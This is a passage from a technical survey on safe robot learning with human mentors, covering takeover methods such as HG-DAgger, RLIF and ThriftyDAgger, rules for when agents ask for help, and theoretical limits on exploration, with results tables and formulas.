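| System | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Neither column counts accidents. Under *UniIntervene++*, the 99.2 per cent of the time without human control includes steps when automatic helpers controlled the robot, which made up more than half of all steps. Much of the success came from the prepared movements. The researchers tested two tasks without them, and the robot learned neither.

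The share of steps that the human controls is also an unreliable measure, because it depends on the operator as well as on the robot. When the task was wiping a whiteboard, the HIL-SERL operator controlled 30.5 per cent of the steps in the UniIntervene study and 63.1 per cent in the later one, though both used the same model of robot arm.

Under UniIntervene++, most human takeovers came early in training, when the policy was immature and could enter unsafe states. In an hour of training, 0.77 per cent of the steps is about 28 seconds. The scheduler's reward has no term for danger beyond the task reward, so a person still has to watch the robot throughout to take over at the right moment.

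## Taking over control and learning from the correction

A takeover keeps the robot safe only while the mentor is steering. But it also provides a record of what a competent person did when the robot was about to make a mistake, and a robot that learns from such records should need fewer rescues. Some methods copy the mentor's actions, while others treat the takeover mainly as a sign that the robot had just made a mistake.

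### Why copied behaviour drifts

A program can train a robot without any trial and error by adjusting its policy π until it reproduces a person's recorded demonstrations. For recorded states s and actions a, it minimises

Σ ‖π(s) − a‖².

This method is called behaviour cloning. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) explain its main weakness in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*. People usually demonstrate along a stable path, so the policy fits poorly everywhere else. After one small error, the robot is in a state that resembles fewer of its examples, which makes the next error more likely.

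If an imitator has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the path at each step and never finds its way back, it spends an average of 37 of the first 100 steps off the path, and 114 of the first 200. An imitator that could recover at once would average one step off the path in the first 100 and two in the first 200.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot to follow a walking person, using about 2,000 steps of demonstrations. The robot's only input was the position and size of the box that a detector drew around the person in the camera image. The demonstrations rarely, if ever, lost sight of the person. When the person walked off sideways and the box disappeared, the robot failed in all 20 trials.

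### DAgger and the problem of who drives

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It collects examples in the states that the learner itself reaches. The learner controls the robot while an expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken. The program adds these labels to the existing data,

D ← D ∪ {(s, π_h(s))},

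where π_h is the expert's policy, then retrains the learner on all of D and lets it drive again. If the learner tends to drift towards a wall, the data will soon contain the actions that lead away from it.

However, the robot never executes the expert's actions. As it heads for the wall, the expert can label every frame "turn left" and the robot will still hit it. Goecks and colleagues trace this objection to a 2013 study in which Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach a quadrotor to avoid obstacles. Ross and colleagues noted that DAgger could not guarantee safety, because the learner might fly into an unfamiliar state while nobody else had control.

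Labelling is also hard to do well when the person isn't controlling the agent. In the quadrotor study, people added the labels after each flight while watching a slowed-down video. They couldn't see the aircraft respond to their labels, which makes it difficult to judge whether a situation called for a slight correction or a sharp turn. DAgger improves the finished policy, but it lets the learner make real mistakes during training.

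### Letting the human take control

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the expert take the controls when the robot gets into trouble. Let I(s) be 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The action that reaches the robot then comes from

(1 − I(s)) π_n + I(s) π_h,

where π_n is the learner's policy. This is Rosenstein and Barto's blending rule with only two settings, full autonomy and none. The learner imitates the person's part of the run by minimising

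−Σ I(s) log π_n(a_h | s),

where a_h is the person's action. The steps that the robot took by itself do not enter the sum.

The person's action now protects the robot as well as labelling the state, but it has to come in time, whereas DAgger's expert could take as long as needed. According to Peng and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger with a vehicle on a straight road, where trouble is fairly easy to see coming.

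Goecks and colleagues combine takeovers with ordinary demonstrations. A person first demonstrates the whole task, then supervises the resulting policy and can take control by holding down a joystick trigger. The program adds corrections to the demonstration data set and keeps minimising the squared error in the background, so the policy starts to use each correction within the same session.

Four people tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform. After 10 demonstrations and 10 supervised flights, the trained quadrotor landed successfully 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent after 20 demonstrations alone. With eight episodes, the rates were 75 per cent for the combined method and 54 per cent for demonstrations alone. Four participants are too few to measure these gaps precisely. The combined method also needed 38 per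 cent less human data in the 20-episode condition, using about 1,575 human actions, or two and a half minutes of steering.

Takeovers without prior demonstrations did worst. The quadrotor began with a random policy and could not yet fly, so people had to rescue it, and it learned much more slowly. This result favours starting with demonstrations for safety reasons too, because a mentor who must constantly rescue a robot has more chances to fail.

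### What else a takeover reveals

Imitation uses only the correction. Peng and colleagues point out that a takeover also indicates that the robot's proposed action was undesirable, and that the robot's actions are presumably acceptable when the person does not step in. Several methods use reinforcement learning to learn from this information.

RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues (2024), treats a takeover as a negative reward. In the Q-learning update, the reward r is set to −1 if the person takes over immediately after the agent's action and 0 otherwise. The agent does not need to copy the person's actions, so it can become better than the person at the task, but it does need the person to take over at the right moments.

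HACO (2022) and Proxy Value Propagation (2023) also need no reward from the task. Both learn values from the human's interventions, and Proxy Value Propagation does so by comparing two actions in the same state. When a person replaces the learner's action a_n with a_h, it trains the value network to minimise

[Q(s, a_h) − B]² + [Q(s, a_n) + B]²,

where B is a positive constant. The correction's value therefore moves towards B and the replaced action's value towards −B. To spread these values to steps without a takeover, the method also minimises

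[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

over all steps. This is the usual Q-learning error with the reward removed. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values. Peng and colleagues' 2025 version for mobile robots sets B to 1 and adds HG-DAgger's imitation term, which keeps the policy close to what people have done.

HIL-SERL keeps the task's own reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and treats corrections as especially useful experience. *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this design. The program stores every step in one memory and copies the corrected steps into a second, which also holds the demonstrations. It draws half of each training batch from each memory. Even if people control only 5 per cent of the steps, corrections and demonstrations make up more than half of each batch on average. As in Safe Sarsa, the value of each action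 moves towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the learner's current policy supplies a′. The full formula also includes a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration.

Their version multiplies the operator's input by a factor λ between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the movement that an existing policy proposes. This scaling makes gentle corrections easy but can weaken emergency ones. If the existing policy drives forward at full speed and λ is 0.5, an operator who pulls fully back only halves the speed. The design therefore includes a separate emergency reset for dangerous states that the operator cannot correct.

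### One takeover under four rules

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a corridor towards a person. It drives forward from 3 metres away to 2 metres away, then proposes to drive forward again. The operator takes over, steers around the person and hands back control. Counting the operator's first action as step one, the robot reaches the end of the corridor on step ten and receives a reward of 1.

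The table shows what the agent learns under each rule when γ is 0.9, B is 1, and unexplored values start at zero. It leaves out the bonus for randomness.

| Method | Driving from 3 to 2 metres | The operator's first action | The proposal to drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Copied | Not used |
| RLIF | −1 | 0 | Not used |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Positive, at most 0.9 | Towards 1 | Towards −1 |
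| HIL-SERL | 0.35 | 0.39 | Not used |

Only RLIF treats the approach as a mistake. An HG-DAgger robot learns to swerve at 2 metres but not to stay farther away. Proxy Value Propagation even gives the approach a positive value, because its second formula passes back the value of the best action at 2 metres, which is the operator's swerve. This does little harm if the robot can swerve reliably, but if it sometimes swerves too late, keeping its distance would be safer.

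Like a penalty for blocked actions, though, RLIF's penalty covers only the dangers the operator notices. If a pillar hides the person from the operator, the robot receives no penalty for driving too close. Only Proxy Value Propagation lowers the value of driving on at 2 metres. The robot never carried out that action, so methods that learn from executed actions have no example of it, and the network has to extrapolate its value.

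### Success rates and human effort

In Peng and colleagues' simulated driving test, a trained program acted as the mentor. It took over whenever the learner chose an action that the program itself had less than a 5 per cent chance of choosing. After 40,000 steps, learners trained with takeovers could make progress on unfamiliar roads, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms had learned almost nothing useful. Peng and colleagues' method also completed more trips than HACO, with less help from the mentor. But the mentor crashed in about 10 per cent of its own trips, so its takeovers could not have prevented every accident during training.

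People supervised the real robots for 2,000 steps per task, or about seven minutes, and training finished within 15 minutes. The researchers then tested a wheeled robot in a corridor, with 20 trials for each part of the task, and compared its results with those of behaviour cloning trained on about the same number of demonstrated steps.

| Part of the task | Behaviour cloning | Training with takeovers |
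|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

Seven minutes of supervision is very little, and the four-legged robot that had lost its walker in every sharp turn then succeeded in all 20 trials. But a robot that fails to pass a walking person in two of 20 trials still needs a mentor, even if it only got stuck in some of those failures.

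*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules on one robot arm, and they performed very differently. The arm had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag, and people corrected it during training. The table gives success rates after training, without human help. SiLRI, a 2025 method, trains an extra network to imitate the corrections and keeps the policy close to that network.

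| Method | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues attribute HACO's failure to its lack of a task reward. The missing reward cannot be the whole explanation, since HACO made progress without one in Peng and colleagues' driving test. An agent can learn a good deal about how to drive from a steering correction, but a robot may learn little about how to lift a sandbag from having its hand moved away from a bad position. Mo and colleagues also changed Proxy Value Propagation for this comparison. They lowered the target value for corrections to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover, to stop it from distorting the task values.

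### Takeovers at inconsistent times

RLIF's penalty is informative only if people take over soon after the mistake. To test how consistently people time their interventions, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*GAINS*, 2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failing robots, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings of the same video. For one of them, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

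At ten actions per second, 3.3 seconds is 33 actions, so the penalty can easily fall on a harmless action. The same action may also bring a penalty in one run but not in another. An ordinary critic learns the average of these outcomes, which hides how bad the worse ones are.

GAINS instead learns the distribution of returns for each action. To choose an action, it draws several candidates from the policy, averages the lower part of each candidate's distribution, and executes the one with the highest average. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher overall average, 4.5. But with its threshold set at the lowest 70 per cent of outcomes, GAINS rates the first at about 2.1 and the second at 4, so it picks the second.

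In a simulated task in which a robot arm arranged boxes, GAINS reached a success rate of 94 per cent, 44 percentage points higher than RLIF and 67 higher than HIL-SERL. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people decided when to intervene but trained programs supplied the corrections, and the researchers had used GAINS to train those programs for the two hardest tasks. GAINS beat the other methods most clearly on those two tasks. On two real robots, where people steered, GAINS reached a success rate of over 90 per cent within an hour. RLIF did badly at inserting a USB plug, probably because the operator could not see the plug well enough to intervene in time.

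### Mentors who need time to adjust

Operators may also make mistakes after they take over. *ROVE* (2026) studies this problem on a humanoid robot with jointed hands. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a supervisor sees trouble, the program pauses. An operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset copies the robot's pose as closely as possible and then takes control.

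Even skilled operators often hesitated at first or pulled the robot's hands back. A policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this behaviour and did worse on both test tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

*ROVE* divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adjustment carries a penalty of 500, so that the critic does not give the fumbling before it credit for the recovery. Only actions that the critic scores clearly higher than usual serve as good examples. Over three rounds of attempts and corrections, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread into a toaster.

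The timing of the penalty may matter, but the evidence is weak. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings unchanged, lowered the success rate from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of three trials out of the 20 run for each setting.

Because the recorded data contain many clumsy recoveries, *ROVE*'s critic is optimistic. If V is its estimate for a state and y is the outcome it learns from, it minimises

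|τ − 1{y < V}| (y − V)²,

where the term 1{y < V} is 1 if the outcome is worse than estimated and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, for example, better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones. If half the runs from a state recover at a cost of 100 and half fail at a cost of 600, the estimate is −150, although the average is −350. This helps the robot find the best way to wipe a board, but it would be dangerous if failure meant falling on someone. GAINS, which looks at the worst outcomes, is better suited to that case.

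### Corrections that are only roughly right

A mentor who wants to prevent harm may simply move the robot somewhere safe, without showing it how to continue the task. Mo and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a preference. Their method, OHP-RL, moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the one the human rejected. A weight β(s) sets how strongly the preference counts, and its target is

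σ(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, ã)),

where ã is the action the robot would choose now and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight is one half if the critic rates both actions equally, and it falls once the critic prefers the robot's action.

In a test of this, people moved the robot away from danger instead of towards the sandbag. SiLRI's success rate dropped from 66 to 30 per cent, while OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52 per cent. A learner that imitates closely thus succeeds much less often when corrections are purely protective, which may tempt operators to steer for progress when they should be keeping the robot safe.

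The weight has its own drawback, because the critic learns only from task success. If a dangerous shortcut reaches the goal sooner, the critic may value it more highly than the mentor's detour, and the mentor's preference then loses influence. This effect is limited when rewards are either 0 or 1, because values then stay roughly in that range and the target cannot fall much below 0.27. The problem did not appear in the bell task, where the weight was highest close to the bell, which a sideways approach could knock over.

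Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, allow for corrections that are precise in some respects and loose in others. When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, their corrections varied about three times as much in one joint as in another. BEE leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its proposals. A separate network predicts the human's correction â and its standard deviation σᵢ for each of D action dimensions. Training tries to keep the final action a within the limit

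(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε.

An error of a given size therefore counts nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the least consistent one. Where people vary, the robot has more freedom to pursue the task reward. BEE succeeded 91 per cent of the time across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 58 per cent for the best alternative tested on all four.

Here too, copying corrections directly with DAgger lowered success on the charging task from 90 to 63 per cent. HIL-SERL and SiLRI failed completely on two other tasks, and the operator had to steer more than 90 per cent of the time. But both methods had to learn from scratch in fewer than 100 episodes, while BEE started from a trained model, so the result is weak evidence of how well they use corrections.

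A mentor's actions can vary even when the choice matters. Suppose a mentor avoids an obstacle by steering left half the time and right the other half. A network that predicts one average with a spread around it, as BEE's does, will predict straight ahead and leave the steering loosely constrained. Zhao and colleagues' tasks did not test this case because they required precise contact in one place.

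### Accidents during training

Most of these experiments cannot show how well takeovers prevent accidents, because the researchers did not report how many accidents happened while the robots were learning.

| Experiment | Who took over | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Goecks and colleagues, simulated quadrotor | Four people | Landings after training, amount of human data |
| Peng and colleagues, simulated driving | A trained program | Success and crashes in tests without the mentor, amount of help |
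| Peng and colleagues, two mobile robots | People | Success in tests after training |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated arms | People chose the moment, trained programs steered | Success, amount of help, safety violations during training |
| Zhang and colleagues, two real arms | People | Success, speed, amount of help |
| *ROVE*, humanoid robot | People | Success |
| Mo and colleagues, real arm | People | Success, speed, amount of help |
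| Zhao and colleagues, real and simulated robots | People | Success, amount of help |

The amount of help is a poor substitute for an accident count, because it depends on the operator as well as on the robot.

Zhang and colleagues counted a safety violation whenever a simulated arm left its workspace, moved too fast or hit itself. In the box task, GAINS's final policy committed no violations. When they let GAINS choose actions without looking at the worst outcomes, it committed an average of 28 more violations during training. A separate change to how the critic learned from large errors reduced violations but lowered the success rate by 31 points, because the robot became too cautious to finish the task.

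These counts don't measure what an attentive mentor could achieve, because the test limited operators to between five and 15 takeovers per episode, depending on the task, to keep the comparison fair. Once operators reached the limit, they had to let any further violations happen.

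## Letting the agent decide when to ask for help

With HG-DAgger, the mentor has to watch the robot constantly to know when to take over, which becomes impractical with several robots at once. If the agent calls for help, the mentor can do other work between calls. The agent then needs a signal that rises in dangerous situations, a threshold at which it calls, and a rule for what happens after the call. If the signal stays low in a dangerous state, the agent doesn't call and nobody is watching to step in.

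### Distance from familiar states

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, test their rule of asking when the current state is too far from every state in memory. The mentor in their algorithm, PI-SRL, is an automatic controller that performs a task safely but not very well. In a new state s, the agent finds the stored state c with the smallest distance

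d(s, c) = √ Σ (sⱼ − cⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the variables that describe a state, such as a car's position and angle. If the distance is at most θ, the agent treats the state as known and uses the action stored with c. Otherwise the mentor acts until the agent is back in a known state, and the mentor's actions join the memory. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the mentor performs the task.

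The agent's memory starts empty, so at first the mentor does everything. In a simulated parking task, the agent handled almost every step itself after 40 to 50 attempts and had no collisions while learning. Copying the mentor's recorded actions did not work as well. In a helicopter-hovering task, an agent that stored 600,000 of the mentor's actions and always copied the one from the most similar state kept crashing, because small errors led it into states the mentor had never visited.

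To become better than its mentor, the agent then adds random variations of typical size σ to its stored actions. Over 500 parking attempts, a σ of 0.0009 caused no collisions but hardly improved the parking. A σ of 0.09 gave the best results but caused an average of 78.8 collisions, or about one in six attempts. The helicopter never crashed at low or medium σ. At high σ it hovered much closer to its target but sometimes crashed. The mentor was available throughout, so in each of these accidents the agent either didn't ask for help or asked too late.

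The distance test also failed to detect a change in the car's steering, because it only checks whether the car has been somewhere similar before. García and Fernández tripled the random error in the steering and set σ to zero, so that the agent tried nothing new. The agent had parked safely before the change, but now it hit the wall repeatedly.

### Disagreement with the expert

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, uses a different signal. A learner drives a simulated racing car from camera images, and the expert is a program that knows the exact positions of the other cars. A second network predicts, without consulting the expert, whether

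(u − u*)² > 0.0025,

where u is the learner's steering angle and u* the expert's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The network therefore flags a state when it expects the two angles to differ by more than 0.05. At this threshold, about 22 per cent of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. The expert drives while the flag is up, and only flagged states go into the training data. Both networks then train again before the next round.

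After ordinary imitation learning, the car drove perfectly on three test tracks as long as it could hand over to the expert. The expert drove 7.11 per cent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 per cent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without the expert. These rounds added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labelled examples, whereas ordinary DAgger would have needed up to 390,000 labels in one round.

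However, each test lasted at most three laps per track, and Zhang and Cho did not report how many accidents happened during training. Their definition of disagreement also leaves out braking. If the learner drives straight at a stationary car while the expert would drive straight and brake, the steering angles match, so the state counts as safe.

A learner can also agree with the expert by accident. Suppose five networks, each trained on a different sample of the expert's data, propose steering angles of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0, which matches an expert who drives straight ahead, but the networks disagree too much for any of them to be trusted here. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, therefore lets the learner act only if the difference between its average action and the expert's is below one limit and the variance of its proposals,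 called doubt, is below another. In the example the variance is 0.08, so with a doubt limit of 0.01 the expert would take control.

*EnsembleDAgger* is based on the idea that a learner should be allowed to differ less from the expert when it is more doubtful, and the two fixed limits approximate this. The rule compares the learner's action with the expert's, so the expert must choose an action at every step. A program can do this easily, but a human would have to keep watching. The method also assumes that the expert has one preferred action in each state. If the expert sometimes passes obstacles on the left and sometimes on the right, the networks may disagree where both choices are safe.

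### Novelty and risk under a budget

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that neither signal is enough alone. A robot may still need help moving a fork towards someone's mouth after doing it many times, because the movement allows little error. A large disagreement with the expert may be harmless when the arm is moving through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

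Their robot measures novelty by the variance within an ensemble, and adds a measure of risk,

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the robot's chance of completing the task after action a, with later success discounted. The robot calls a human if either measure exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when its own proposal is close to the human's action and the risk is below the median of the states it has visited. This second risk limit is stricter than the first, which stops control from switching back and forth.

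The mentor chooses how often the robot should ask for help, such as on 1 per cent of time steps. The program then sets the thresholds for novelty and risk so that 1 per cent of the robot's past states exceed each one. In a simulated task, novelty triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. The total was nearly twice the target because the 1 per cent applies to each test separately. The target covers only the number of calls, not their length, and in successful training episodes the human performed about 42 per cent of all actions.

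The task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger, HG-DAgger, and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that makes each intervention last longer. It also includes ThriftyDAgger with only one of its two tests.

| Method | Interventions per successful training episode | Human share of actions | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
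| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 18% | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 11% | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 17% | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Novelty test only | 0.99 | 7% | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk test only | 0.79 | 33% | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 42% | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The last column is the most relevant to safety, since it shows how often a trained robot failed even though it could have asked a person for help. LazyDAgger failed in nine of 20 attempts. ThriftyDAgger had no failures, but with only 20 attempts, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. Its higher success rate without human help may partly come from the extra human data, since people performed about twice as many actions per successful episode as with HG-DAgger.

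The intervention counts leave out unsuccessful episodes, so an episode that failed because the robot never called for help doesn't lower the average. As with UniIntervene, failure means not finishing the task, so a robot that reliably reaches its goal by sweeping past someone's face does not trigger a call.

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 interventions. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22.1 times, and the robots completed 3.0 tasks. With HG-DAgger, people intervened 10.6 times, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. This supports letting robots decide when to ask for help, at least when one person supervises several of them. But under ThriftyDAgger each robot was idle for an average of 25.8 of the 350 time steps, which is acceptable only where standing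 still is safe.

On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. With a human available to help, both succeeded every time, averaging 0.4 interventions per attempt.

Some methods limit the total number of queries instead of their rate. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) let an agent learning Atari games ask a teacher for advice whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that adapts to recent values. They estimate uncertainty by running a second network 100 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its Q-values vary. After the queries run out, the agent can consult a learned model of the teacher. The method is a reasonable way to speed up learning, as they intended, although it did not outperform earlier methods.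 It is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes, because the agent may not reach a dangerous state until it has used all its queries.

### Agents that ask after the mistake

Asking for help prevents harm only if the agent asks in time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the platform game CoinRun. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, where the coin could be anywhere, it often jumped over the coin and kept running right. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

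The researchers first tried five signals based on the agent's choice of action, such as the probability of its top-rated action or how evenly it spread probability across all actions. They used the training levels to set each signal's threshold for asking for help. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever it was less confident than in 80 per cent of its training steps. Across 1,000 test levels, the agent collected more coins with each of the five signals than without help, and the signals did not differ significantly from one another.

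But the agent mostly asked for help at the wall on the far right, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin first appeared. A threshold at the 20th percentile also produced requests on about 20 per cent of steps in the new levels. If the agent had found these levels less familiar than its training levels, it should have asked more often than that.

Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary inputs into a small sphere and treats anything far from the centre as unusual. It worked only slightly better than the first five signals when applied to the screen image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It worked better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, but the agent's requests for help still did not coincide with the coin appearing. Asking at random did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than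 the signals based on actions, probably because random requests also come early in a level, while the mentor can still guide the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better a rule for asking could be, they trained two programs on the test levels to choose between agent and mentor at each step. Both did far better than random asking, and better than the mentor playing alone. The program given the screen as input asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other was given only the agent's internal representation. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent) than when it was not (13.4 per cent), and its requests were concentrated on ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the agent had no internal representation of the coin.

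### Why a confidently wrong agent does not ask

In CoinRun, running right led to the coin in every training level. Training therefore made the agent confident about running right, and moving the coin did not reduce that confidence.

The other signals could fail in the same way, though nobody has tested them all on this problem. The members of an ensemble trained on the original levels would probably agree on running right. SafeDAgger's second network takes the learner's internal activations as input, so it could not react to a coin that those activations don't represent. ThriftyDAgger would estimate a low risk, since running right had always succeeded before. A signal based on the distance between two states might hardly change when one small object moves.

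Asking at random avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. It works well if the mentor has many chances to help. If help on any one of 20 steps would be enough, an agent that asks on a random 10 per cent of steps gets help 88 per cent of the time. But the agent gets help only 10 per cent of the time if a single step decides whether a car hits someone. CoinRun resembles the first case, so success there is no reason to rely on random asking to prevent catastrophes that depend on one action.

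*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each agent first mastered its training tasks, then faced altered versions, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. It had to choose its rule for asking for help before it met either the new tasks or the expert. The score was the task reward minus a penalty for every step under expert control, and the researchers combined results across several penalty sizes.

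No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, was among the more successful methods. Signals based on the agent's action probabilities, or on the scores used to compute them, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. A rule trained with access to the expert and the new tasks scored substantially better than the best ordinary method in ten environments, so the simple thresholds missed useful information.

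To choose thresholds without the expert, Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by training a deliberately weak agent and letting it ask the normal agent for help on the training tasks. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions instead improved the results only slightly in most environments, so badly chosen thresholds were not the main problem. However, they had excluded environments where they could not build a suitable weak agent, which may make the simulation look more reliable than it is.

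Among the rules trained with full access, those that saw the raw environment usually did better than those that saw only the agent's internal state. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty. An agent that learns alongside its mentor could train a better rule as it goes, but it would need examples of situations where it should have asked for help. The study also used programs as experts and did not count accidents separately, so an agent could score well despite a few severe accidents.

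### Where to set the threshold

If the agent asks for help at a lower threshold of uncertainty, it makes more queries and misses fewer dangers, but each further danger it catches takes more queries than the last. As an invented example, suppose an agent passes through 100,000 states, of which 1,000 are dangerous. It is unsure what to do in 800 of these and confidently wrong in the other 200, where it is no more uncertain than in safe states.

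| Agent asks when uncertainty exceeds | Queries | Missed dangers, agent unsure | Missed dangers, agent confidently wrong | All missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,392 | 400 | 198 | 598 |
| 0.5 | 5,680 | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| 0.2 | 20,640 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 50,400 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds about 13 queries for each additional danger found, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds about 500. At 0.2, the agent asks for help in every dangerous state where it is unsure. It still misses 16 per cent of dangerous states, all where it is sure, so a test using only dangerous states where it is unsure would show a miss rate of zero.

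At a threshold of 0.1, the agent asks for help in half of all states but still misses half of the dangers it is confidently wrong about, so for these dangers the signal is no better than asking at random. To catch them all, the agent would have to ask at nearly every step, unless the designer can assume something about how dangerous states resemble those the mentor has already judged.

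## Guarantees for agents that reason over possible worlds

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without asking for help because it had learned only one interpretation of its task. A Bayesian agent holds many models of its environment, including some in which its next action is fatal, and gives each a weight equal to the probability that the model is true. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model assigned to what the agent then observed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if the agent has two models with equal weights, and they assigned the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

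An agent that reasons over possible worlds can be wary of a danger it has never encountered if one of its world models includes that danger and the agent still gives that model some weight. Theorists have used this idea to work out when an agent should let a mentor act and to prove guarantees about the result. The agents in these proofs are idealised, and some would need unlimited computing power.

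### Why an agent that has to try everything ruins itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far, V*(h) the highest value that any policy could still achieve, and V(h) the value of the agent's own policy. The guarantee is that, with probability 1,

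V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time goes on, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. This is the lenient standard by which a trapped agent counts as performing perfectly.

But an agent with this guarantee can never stop experimenting. Suppose it tries a ten-step plan five times, gets poor results, and gives the plan up for good. Some other computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth attempt. In that environment, an agent that never makes the sixth attempt falls short of the best possible value forever, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument applies to the seventh attempt and every later one, so the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

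Some of those plans are dangerous, and an agent that keeps repeating a plan with even a 1 per cent chance of destroying it will not survive indefinitely. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, the agent eventually either causes it or loses any real opportunity to do so. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call this loss of opportunity "incapacitation". For example, a person who could not hurt themselves even with a pen would be able to do little else.

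The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring. It also sets no time limit, so a robot that runs for a year might well survive. Practical algorithms don't come with a guarantee for every computable environment, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. But designers who want safe exploration have to give up this guarantee, because an agent that never tries a dangerous action can't rule out that it leads to high reward.

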